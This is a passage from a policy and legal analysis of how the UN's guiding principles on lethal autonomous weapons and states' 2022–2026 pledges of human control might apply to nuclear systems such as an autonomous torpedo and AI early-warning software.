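| Discussed in September 2025 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Select and engage a target |
| 18 December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" of the two | Identify, select and engage a target |
| 5 June 2026 | Weapons and "functionally integrated" components | Identify, select and engage a target |
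| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Weapons and components "operating together" | Identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The chair said that "operating together" meant the same as the earlier wording, "functionally integrated", but Sari doubts it. A launcher is functionally integrated with a missile because the missile cannot fly without it. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the earlier wording would have left the station out. "Operating together" describes a looser connection. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, different sensors may find the target on different days, and Sari points out that nobody could then say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the phrase could even cover equipment that is merely capable of contributing to an attack.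 The same question of what counts as part of the weapon would arise for nuclear command, where sensors and software serve many users at once.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair put several understandings on record, which are preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. One was that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets within which the system makes its own choice. A system of the second kind is still a LAWS.

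Türkiye then said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, that "must" in the text referred only to duties a state already had, and that human control did not mean constant direct control in every phase of use. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Other delegations accepted the same paragraphs as a step towards one.

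Diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia had asked for late changes and deletions. Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the final day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that a senior diplomat thought the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines, and Russia, India and Türkiye supported that approach. The United States had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One diplomat welcomed these requests as a sign that it was still trying to reach a consensus.

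The group adopted its report that evening. Sari calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states had agreed for the first time on a full set of elements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less enthusiastic, saying that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Both judgements are reasonable, since the report contained a shared text that had not existed three years earlier, but its supporters had accepted weaker wording and reservations like Türkiye's to get it.

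### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the elements. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, as JURIST reported. They argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Russia replied that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Everyone accepts that humanitarian law applies, so the dispute was over whether its general duties are precise enough. The duty of precaution, for instance, does not specify how many hours a drone may search for targets unsupervised.

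Support for a treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, though JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

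*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International and plainly wanted a treaty, but his account is unusually detailed. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in brackets. Delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A heavily qualified sentence described the future text as mainly clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

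On Friday afternoon, a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, and nobody seemed to know what the term meant. During the night the proposal changed to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still contained an offer to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both expressions had been removed from the text by half past three.

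The mandate that Løvold quotes is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

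The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, and it produced a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start, and the committee could decide by vote. The new LAWS mandate does not specify a treaty or allow decisions by vote, so Russia, the United States or any other party can still block a protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

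Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Principle (k) does not prevent this. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, groups of willing states negotiated separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

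## What the principles would require of nuclear systems

Under principle (a), international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". A nuclear torpedo is a weapons system, so the principle appears to cover it. But the parties adopted all eleven principles under a convention on "certain conventional weapons", and principle (k) places their work within that convention's "objectives and purposes".

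### "All weapons systems" in a convention on conventional weapons

The CCW never defines "conventional". Its article on scope, in the text published by the United Nations, refers only to types of armed conflict. The word matters more in Article 8, which lets any party propose further protocols, but only on "other categories of conventional weapons", according to UNODA. A government that proposed a protocol on nuclear torpedoes would therefore have to argue that a nuclear torpedo is conventional. That contradicts the word's ordinary meaning, which Reaching Critical Will gives as weapons that do not derive from chemical, nuclear or biological sources.

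The history of the convention also supports the narrow reading, because leaving nuclear weapons out helped make the convention possible. Sandoz (2010), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, traces the separation of nuclear from conventional weapons to the Geneva conference of 1949. The United States would not accept a possible ban on using nuclear weapons, and several other states refused to discuss limits on particular weapons unless nuclear weapons were included. As a result, the Geneva Conventions left out most of the rules on how to fight. After years of deadlock, governments sent nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to disarmament talks, mainly on the argument that a ban on using them could not be separated from rules on making and owning them. This left governments free to negotiate limits on other weapons, including those in the CCW.

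Principle (a) and parts of (b), (d) and (e) still hold for nuclear weapons, because they restate law that exists independently of the CCW. Any government could choose to apply the rest to its nuclear forces. If it did not, other states could hardly accuse it of ignoring the principles, because they are non-binding even for the weapons they were written for.

### The 1996 opinion and Additional Protocol I

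The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the main authority on how humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. It is an advisory opinion, so it does not bind states as a judgment would. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons and that any use must comply with humanitarian law. By eleven votes to three, they found no comprehensive ban on the weapons as such. The Court's president used his casting vote to break a seven-to-seven tie in favour of the finding that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But the Court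 could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. Nuclear-armed states say they keep the weapons for that situation.

The Court also rejected the idea that humanitarian law might not cover nuclear weapons because its principles predate them. It reasoned that those principles apply to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all told the Court that the law of war governs nuclear weapons. By 1996, therefore, they had already accepted what principle (a) would require of them.

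They disagree about which rules that law includes. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, restated the older rules on the conduct of war and added new ones, such as bans on reprisals against civilians and on causing widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. When the United States signed the protocol that year, it declared that the new rules were not intended to affect nuclear weapons and did not regulate or prohibit their use. It never ratified the treaty. The United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, stating that the new rules apply only to conventional weapons and leave other international law unaffected. France joined in 2001 and declared that the whole protocol concerns only conventional weapons.

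These statements affect the newer, more detailed obligations in Additional Protocol I but leave the older customary rules in place, including distinction and proportionality. The Court declined to rule on whether the protocol covers nuclear weapons, but it observed that the protocol had not replaced the customary law that does. The Soviet Union ratified the protocol in 1989 without a similar declaration, and Russia is still a party, so the legal case for applying the protocol in full is stronger for Poseidon than for a British Trident missile. A promise that humanitarian law applies "fully" to nuclear weapons would therefore mean different things for Russia, Britain and the United States.

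### Does a nuclear weapon select its target?

The legal title is one obstacle to applying the principles. Another is that the talks on LAWS concern weapons that find and choose targets, and most nuclear systems do neither.

The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* uses a distinction from a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. "Autonomy at rest" refers to software that plans or gives expert advice, while "autonomy in motion" refers to robots and vehicles. A model used to advise a president on whether an attack is under way is an example of autonomy at rest, and a Poseidon-type torpedo is an example of autonomy in motion.

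A weapon is not a LAWS merely because it moves without a crew. A ballistic missile no longer communicates with people after launch and may make small corrections to hold its trajectory, but Hruby and Miller do not count it as fully autonomous because people chose its target and course beforehand. They reach the same conclusion about nuclear bombers and submarines, whose crews launch weapons at preselected targets. In 2021 they found that no existing nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle met their definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

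They judged Poseidon to be "probably semi-autonomous". They reasoned that its warhead is large enough to make precision unnecessary, whether the target is a coastal city or a group of aircraft carriers, and that its point of detonation is probably set before it leaves port. However, they thought states might later want nuclear weapons that could find and pursue mobile targets such as carrier groups. A torpedo that recognised and followed a carrier group would be selecting a target, so a software change could turn the same vehicle, with the same warhead, into a LAWS.

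Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) tried to turn the eleven principles into more detailed guidance in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, a proposal to the GGE. They suggested that the guidance was particularly relevant when the operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force and has not identified a specific target before activating the weapon. A torpedo sent to a chosen port meets neither condition, while one sent to hunt for carriers could meet both. The proposal does not mention nuclear weapons, although two of its six sponsors have them.

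But target selection matters less for the eleven principles themselves. Five refer to weapons in general: (a) to "all weapons systems", (b) to "weapons systems", (d) to "any emerging weapons system", (e) to any new weapon, means or method of warfare, and (g) to emerging technologies in "any weapons systems". Only (c), (f), (h), (i) and (k) refer to emerging technologies "in the area of" LAWS, and even that phrase could include technology merely related to such weapons. The wording of several principles could therefore cover a missile flying to fixed coordinates. However, the general principles mostly repeat duties that states already have, so they would add little.

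The adviser is harder to fit in, because it neither selects nor engages a target. The characterisation also requires that the system can act without human intervention, which it cannot do if a president has to order the launch. A lawyer might cite the wording of September 2026, which covers components "operating together", to treat the adviser, the command network and the missiles as a single weapon, but that weapon would still not meet this requirement. Advisory software therefore falls more clearly outside the rules on LAWS the more strictly a state keeps a human in the loop.

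### The principles applied to a torpedo and an adviser

The table below assumes that an officer has chosen the torpedo's target, and that the model reports whether an attack is under way without proposing a response. The table also sets aside the argument from the CCW's title, except where a principle mentions the convention.

| Principle | Poseidon-type torpedo | Model advising a president |
|---|---|---|
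| (a) Humanitarian law applies | Applies as written | Nothing to hold on to: the law governs the launch, but the model is not a weapon |
| (b) Human responsibility | Applies as written | Applies as written to the president's decision |
| (c) Human-machine interaction | Needs rewording to cover a weapon with a fixed target | Needs rewording: the aim should be an accurate warning as well as a lawful attack |
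| (d) Accountability and chain of command | Needs rewording: refers to weapons "in the framework of the CCW" | Needs rewording for the same reason, and to cover software |
| (e) Legal review | Applies as written to Russia; France and the United Kingdom could dispute it for their own weapons | Needs rewording: asks whether a use is lawful, not whether a warning is right |
| (f) Security and proliferation | Needs rewording: weaker than existing nuclear obligations | Needs rewording to cover software, though its concern with hacking and false data fits well |
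| (g) Risk assessment | Applies as written | Needs rewording to cover software outside a weapon |
| (h) Technology that helps compliance | Needs rewording to cover a weapon with a fixed target | Nothing to hold on to: detecting an attack does not make the response lawful |
| (i) No anthropomorphizing | Needs rewording to name nuclear systems | Needs rewording to name advisory software |
| (j) Peaceful uses | Needs rewording: covers only measures taken under the CCW | Needs rewording for the same reason |
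| (k) The CCW as a framework | Nothing to hold on to: the CCW covers conventional weapons | Nothing to hold on to, for the same reason |

Four principles apply as written to the torpedo, at least for Russia, but only one applies to the adviser. These counts can mislead because some of the other principles need only a change of name, while others would have to serve a different purpose.

### What humanitarian law would ask of a nuclear torpedo

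Suppose an officer sends the torpedo to a naval base beside a large city. The base is a military objective, so aiming at it can satisfy the rule of distinction. Proportionality is much harder to satisfy, because the officer would have to conclude that the expected deaths in the city were not excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the base. With a warhead rumoured to yield several megatons, it is difficult to see how anyone could conclude that in good faith, except perhaps by appealing to the extreme case that the Court left open.

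The law might be easier to satisfy if the target were a fleet in mid-ocean. The United Kingdom told the Court that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. A torpedo that hunts for warships could therefore kill far fewer civilians than one that follows a stored route to a port, but it raises more concerns about control under the LAWS principles because the torpedo, rather than a person, chooses the target. However, Poseidon's rumoured yield is not low, and a torpedo that chose its own targets might mistake a merchant convoy for a fleet.

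The 2022 proposal would forbid weapons designed to cause civilian harm that would "invariably" be excessive. Russia could argue that this rule does not cover a weapon like Poseidon by pointing to a single plausible target far from civilians. The proposal would also require that a weapon's effects can be anticipated and controlled well enough to satisfy distinction and proportionality. That requirement would be harder for Poseidon to meet, since currents and wind would spread radioactive material from a nuclear explosion in water well beyond the target.

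None of these problems depends much on who or what steers the torpedo. Firing the same warhead at the same port from a crewed submarine would raise the same objection under humanitarian law. Autonomy adds the possibility that the weapon goes to the wrong place, or that its owner cannot stop it after circumstances change. Humanitarian law covers the first risk through the duty of precaution. It also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, but a commander who has lost contact with the torpedo cannot do so.

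Principle (h) would encourage states to consider the legal benefits of autonomy too. Hruby and Miller suggest that nuclear weapons able to locate targets more precisely might let states use fewer and smaller warheads. That would make proportionality easier to satisfy, but only if states actually reduced their yields. Poseidon's designers seem to have done the opposite, using a very large warhead to make precision unnecessary.

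### Legal review of a nuclear weapon

Principle (e) comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The organisation Article 36, named after the provision, notes that the principle begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". This wording ties the principle to the treaty and avoids implying that the whole duty binds every state as customary law.

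The principle therefore applies very unevenly to nuclear weapons. Russia has the treaty obligation and made no exception for nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom could argue that their declarations exempt them. The United States is not a party to the treaty, though Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

It is also unclear what a review of a nuclear warhead would decide. Under the 1996 opinion, using the weapon would generally be unlawful but perhaps not always, so a lawyer who had to find only one potentially lawful use could approve it. A review could be more useful if it examined what danger the software adds. For the torpedo, reviewers might ask what it does if it loses track of its position, whether it can mistake one port for another, and whether anyone can disable it after release. The 2022 proposal would require a new review if a modification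 significantly changed the use of an existing weapon, and software that let a torpedo choose among ships would surely count.

Principle (g) might achieve more than (e) because it isn't limited to legality. Article 36 calls it perhaps the only principle that creates room for progress, since risk assessments could include sources of unpredictability and harms that humanitarian law does not count. For a nuclear system, the most important of these is probably accidental war. The six governments wanted designers to consider the risks of "unintended engagements" and loss of control as well as civilian casualties. They also listed possible safeguards, including limits on how long and how far a weapon operates and mechanisms that make it destroy or deactivate itself. These safeguards would also make sense for a nuclear torpedo, but its owner would still have to recover the reactor and warhead from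 the seabed.

### What the proliferation clause would add

If negotiators copied the proliferation clause in principle (f) into a nuclear agreement unchanged, it would be much weaker than existing law, because it would only require states to "consider" something they must already prevent. The NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, prohibits all states from helping non-state groups acquire such weapons.

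The clause could add to the NPT by covering parts of the system that the treaty does not. The treaty prohibits transfers of nuclear weapons, but not of the uncrewed vehicle or its navigation software. Another nuclear-armed state could buy these and add its own warhead. The vehicle also creates a physical security problem that a guarded silo does not, because another state or an armed group could try to capture a torpedo that had broken down at sea with no crew to defend it.

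The same clause could do harm if applied to warning software. Hruby and Miller note that in 2019 Russia announced it was helping China to build an early-warning system. If a better system reduces the risk of a false alarm, its spread may make other countries safer. But the recipient might also adopt a policy of launching on warning, which it could not do before. A rule on the proliferation of nuclear AI would therefore need to distinguish software that helps a state avoid mistakes from software that helps it attack sooner, though the same program may do both.

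### Why the adviser needs different rules

Humanitarian law does not address the central danger of an AI adviser. Suppose a president receives a false warning from a model that hundreds of missiles are approaching, and orders an attack on the supposed attacker's missile silos. Under humanitarian law, the legality of such an order depends on the information available to the person who gave it. The 2022 proposal repeats this standard, referring to judgements made "in good faith" on the information available at the time. The president might therefore comply with distinction, and perhaps even claim to have respected proportionality, while starting a nuclear war because of a software error.

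The mistake falls under a different part of international law, the UN Charter, which allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. A false warning is not an armed attack. The preamble to the guiding principles refers to the Charter, but none of the eleven principles develops the point. This is understandable because the principles concern the use of weapons in a war that has already begun, but a text about nuclear warning would have to start with how to avoid the war.

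Principle (b) applies to the president's order but is almost impossible to violate, because the president is responsible for the launch regardless of how good the advice was or whether there was time to question it. The principle would assign blame after a launch but do little to prevent one.

Principle (c) would be more useful if it required that people be able to check a warning independently of the model, instead of requiring human-machine interaction that ensures lawful use. Hruby and Miller warned that a human in the loop may struggle to notice an error in AI-produced results, or to work out an independent answer in time.

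Existing procedures involve people at different points. At NORAD, analysts work to confirm a satellite's detection before sending the warning to the country's leaders. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership while the duty operator reports through a separate channel. The operator can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further. Both arrangements keep humans involved, but the Russian leadership may receive the machine's warning before it hears any doubts. The current wording of (c) would not help a negotiator choose between them, since it allows interaction to take "various forms".

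In February 2020 US General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the military command responsible for defending North America, argued for putting humans on the loop instead of in it for missile detection, so that the system could work at machine speed. His argument did not extend to launch, but it shows how a state could keep its promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons while reducing human checks on the information behind that decision.

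The security part of principle (f) needs the least change for the adviser because it already mentions hacking and false data. Hruby and Miller describe how a third party could send fake signals or images of an incoming missile attack. An enemy could also alter the data used to train the model, and the model's owner might discover this only after the model had made a mistake. These dangers are arguably worse for an adviser than for a torpedo, because a false warning could lead to the launch of an entire arsenal.

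Principle (i) would help with drafting. A rule that AI must not "decide" to launch suggests a machine with intentions of its own, when in practice people would have written software that sends an order under certain conditions and connected it to the weapons. A more precise rule would prohibit people from making that connection, and would also cover a simple trigger that contained no AI.

Principle (h) would fit software that estimates the effects of a nuclear response, which attack-warning software does not do. Hruby and Miller point out that software could use current weather and population data to calculate the blast, radiation and other effects of possible responses. A president who saw those estimates would be better able to judge proportionality.

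### Who has proposed an extension

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published Hruby and Miller's paper in August 2021. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and had just become the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security. The paper is an obvious starting point for extending the LAWS principles to nuclear weapons, though it does not propose this and never mentions the eleven principles. It refers to the UN talks only in passing, noting that about thirty states had called for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

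It makes three recommendations. First, the United States should prioritise research into low-risk and fail-safe uses of AI, publish what it safely can, and encourage other nuclear-armed states to do similar work. Second, nuclear-armed states should declare their policies on human control. Hruby and Miller offer three sample declarations: nuclear use will always require human authorisation; states will not develop fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems; and decision-support software will always include non-nuclear options. Third, governments should discuss the risks and explore possible standards, limits or bans.

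Elsewhere in the paper, Hruby and Miller write that "a ban on fully autonomous systems should be considered". They would allow some semi-autonomy under such an agreement as the technology improves. They also discuss a narrower proposal by the nuclear policy specialists Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller think this might deserve consideration later, but that a ban on all fully autonomous systems is more prudent for now and probably easier to verify.

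They would probably support a rule like those under discussion for LAWS, since they use a similar definition and want to ban the most autonomous systems. But it would be wrong to cite the paper as support for bringing nuclear weapons into the CCW. It also does not clearly support a ban on Poseidon, which they considered probably semi-autonomous. Their proposals for decision support also differ considerably from the LAWS principles. The requirement to show a leader non-nuclear options, for example, has no equivalent among the eleven principles.

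Project Ploughshares' *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes extension much more directly. The Canadian peace organisation wants a "clear prohibition" on autonomy in weapons of mass destruction, "such as nuclear weapons". It says existing agreements already prohibit weapons of mass destruction but need strengthening to deal with autonomy. The claim that they are already prohibited overstates current law on nuclear weapons, because the TPNW binds none of the states that have them. Without a definition of autonomy, the proposed wording might also prohibit the guidance system of an ordinary ballistic missile, and it would not necessarily cover a model that only gives advice.

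In the same UN consultation, the *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of medical groups, warns of nuclear escalation from "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy in nuclear command and control". This brings command software into a discussion otherwise about weapons. It supports treating the two subjects together politically, but it does not resolve how to fit them under one definition.

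Rules on conventional LAWS could also protect nuclear forces without being extended to them. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang argue that the LAWS talks pay more attention to violations of humanitarian law than to nuclear risks. They worry that drone swarms could find mobile missile launchers, or that a malfunctioning drone could damage one during a crisis and make its owner fear a larger attack. They therefore want binding rules that require constant human oversight of autonomous weapons and automatic shutdown of any device that loses radio contact with its controllers. If the shutdown rule also applied to nuclear weapons, it would effectively ban Poseidon, which could not maintain ordinary radio contact deep underwater.

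Su and colleagues find that the LAWS talks have influenced how governments think about human control of nuclear weapons, especially by emphasising accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene. Formal negotiations had not followed by early 2025, and SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) reported no discussion of establishing governance frameworks specifically for AI and nuclear weapons.

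Noah Greene, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the eleven principles too weak to build on. In *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), he objects that states can abandon them at will, that nobody can enforce them, and that they mostly refer to existing agreements. He proposes a separate agreement among nuclear-armed states, led by the five permanent members of the Security Council, to ban research and development of both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

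Greene's ban would avoid the problem of target selection, because it would cover a system that fires independently at a target a human has already chosen. But it would need to define "semi-autonomous" carefully, since Hruby and Miller use the term for a torpedo that merely steers itself. Greene's proposal begins with the 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop. He welcomes the promise but does not trust it to last if other nuclear powers start automating their forces.

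## Pledges by nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress, recommended that key states each affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. By May 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar statements, including the American one that Greene doubts, but they did not all promise the same thing.

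### The Western formula of 2022

Britain made the first of these pledges in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, which the Arms Control Association quotes. Britain promised that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue however it used AI in its strategic systems. This wording establishes who is in charge but does not specify what machines may do, so a prime minister who acted on a machine's warning and advice would still have political control.

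Two months later Britain, France and the United States went further in a joint paper for the NPT Review Conference, where the treaty's parties periodically review how it is working. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This wording extends the pledge beyond the decision itself to the warning and advice a leader receives beforehand and the transmission of the order afterwards.

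In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, with two changes. It promised a human "in the loop" instead of "control and involvement", and it covered presidential decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start. The addition matters because an order to stop would have to get through if a president learned that a warning was false.

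The State Department then proposed this wording to other governments. In February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague, it published a draft political declaration with twelve proposals. The nuclear sentence was central, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, notes that the current version of the declaration no longer contains it. A state can therefore endorse the declaration without committing itself to anything on nuclear command. The sentence may have been removed because most of the governments that Washington hoped would sign had no nuclear weapons.

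The *Blueprint for Action*, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), repeated the formula. Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan endorsed it. China did not, although it had signed a more general call to action at the 2023 conference in The Hague.

### China, India and Pakistan

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes their statement as an echo of the 2022 joint paper, but the statement is much narrower because it leaves out both the information behind the decision and the steps that carry it out. It was still a real change for China. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) had found that Chinese official sources did not directly address the role of AI in nuclear weapons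 systems.

China's next statement, a white paper on arms control, was more general. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) dates it to 27 November 2025. The white paper called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Its wording is closer to guiding principle (b) for LAWS than to the Western formula, and warning software is not a weapons system. Yet warning is part of nuclear command, and China's April 2026 report to the NPT's parties, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is improving.

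India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" could cover moving weapons or raising their alert level as well as using them. He did not mention the information people would use to make those decisions.

In its reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI, Pakistan wrote that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It said it supported this principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. The NPT's definition of that term excludes Pakistan, so the reply could be read strictly as supporting the principle without committing Pakistan to it. Pakistan's endorsement of the REAIM *Blueprint* is stronger evidence of its position.

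### Russia's sentence and its objection to "meaningful human control"

Russia made a clear statement on human control of nuclear weapons in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference. As translated in *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an analysis published shortly before the conference opened in April, Russia says it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and that this remains constant "against the backdrop of technological progress". *Messages from Moscow* calls the statement encouraging and says it has no known Russian precedent.

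The passage also refers to the country's top leaders, who exercise either "strict control" or "strict oversight", depending on the translation. The Russian word *kontrol* can mean either, and the difference matters because a leader can oversee a process without approving each step.

Elsewhere in the report, Russia points out that under its doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, which is meant to work if the president is dead. Russia could answer that the president decides in advance by activating the system.

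In its comments on resolution 79/239, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and accepted that the human decision-maker bears responsibility. But it opposed using several common terms for human control in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them: "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and the list "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". In Russia's view, each government may choose its own means of control.

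The complaint that "meaningful" control is vague is fair, because a state that accepted the term could not know in advance what others would accuse it of violating. But governments define terms by negotiating them, and Russia has resisted negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia's own phrase, "decisive human involvement", is also undefined in international law.

### The American and French reports

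The United States restated its pledge in its report to the 2026 conference, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The 2022 version had "all actions critical to" before "informing", but the new one omits that phrase. The new wording could be stricter, because it no longer exempts actions that are not critical. It could also be looser, because one human somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough, whereas the old text required one for every critical action. Nothing suggests that the Trump administration intended either change. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon's policy chief has said there will be no new review, so this pledge is the administration's main statement on the subject.

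France's report for the same conference, *Report in the context of actions 5, 20 and 21 of the Final Document* (2025), recalls the 2022 commitment. It also states that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons and that the president sets the operational status of the forces.

### Israel and North Korea

Neither Israel nor North Korea is known to have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Israel has never confirmed having such weapons, so it could hardly make that pledge. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch that strike or officers would, acting on orders they already had. Officers could do it without a machine, as under American pre-delegation. Even so,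 no other nuclear-armed state has publicly promised anything so close to an automatic launch.

### What each wording would permit

Suppose software merges satellite and radar data, classifies the combined data as a missile attack, and puts a warning on the president's screen before any officer has checked it. The president reads the warning and orders retaliation.

Biden and Xi's wording allows a president to decide to use nuclear weapons based on a software warning that no one has checked, because a human still makes the decision. The 2022 joint paper does not allow this if the warning counts as an action "critical to informing" the decision, and it is hard to think of a more critical one. Under that reading, someone would have to check the software's conclusion before it reached the president.

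| Pledge | What humans must control | Is the unchecked warning allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | "Human political control" of the weapons | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France and United States, August 2022; also the first US political declaration (2023) and the REAIM *Blueprint* (2024) | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the decision | No, if the warning is "critical" |
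| United States, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | No, on the same condition |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| China, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Probably, because the software is not a weapon |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| Pakistan, reply to resolution 79/239 | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes, but not under the *Blueprint*, which it endorsed |
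| Russia, 2026 report | "Decisive" involvement "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, 2026 report | "Informing and executing the President's decisions" | Unclear: one human anywhere in the process might be enough |

The wordings also differ on what can happen after a human decides to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's wording would allow software to choose which missiles to fire and send the order to the crews by itself, but the Western formula would not.

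The Western formula rules out some things American commanders have wanted. General O'Shaughnessy's 2020 proposal to put humans on the loop for missile detection would conflict with the Nuclear Posture Review, unless missile detection is not considered critical to informing the president. But the formula can be easy to satisfy, because an officer with no way to question the software would still be in the loop.

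The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed is a harder case. A government could claim that it respects human control over "the decision to use", since the president would have chosen the responses in advance, but it could not easily claim that a human was involved in executing that decision.

### How the five nuclear-weapon states read the commitment

Official wording does not show how officials interpret it. Saltini tried to find this out for the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT in a 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The network commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the literature on Britain, China, France and Russia, and used public documents for the United States. Experts from all five countries then compared their views in confidential meetings. The US State Department funded the project.

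Saltini found that all five states reject full automation of nuclear decisions. All five also see AI as valuable for early warning, intelligence, decision support and communications, which are largely the functions the narrower pledges leave out. Each worries that a rival will adopt advanced AI first. She found very little debate about how AI in these supporting systems would affect the rest of nuclear command.

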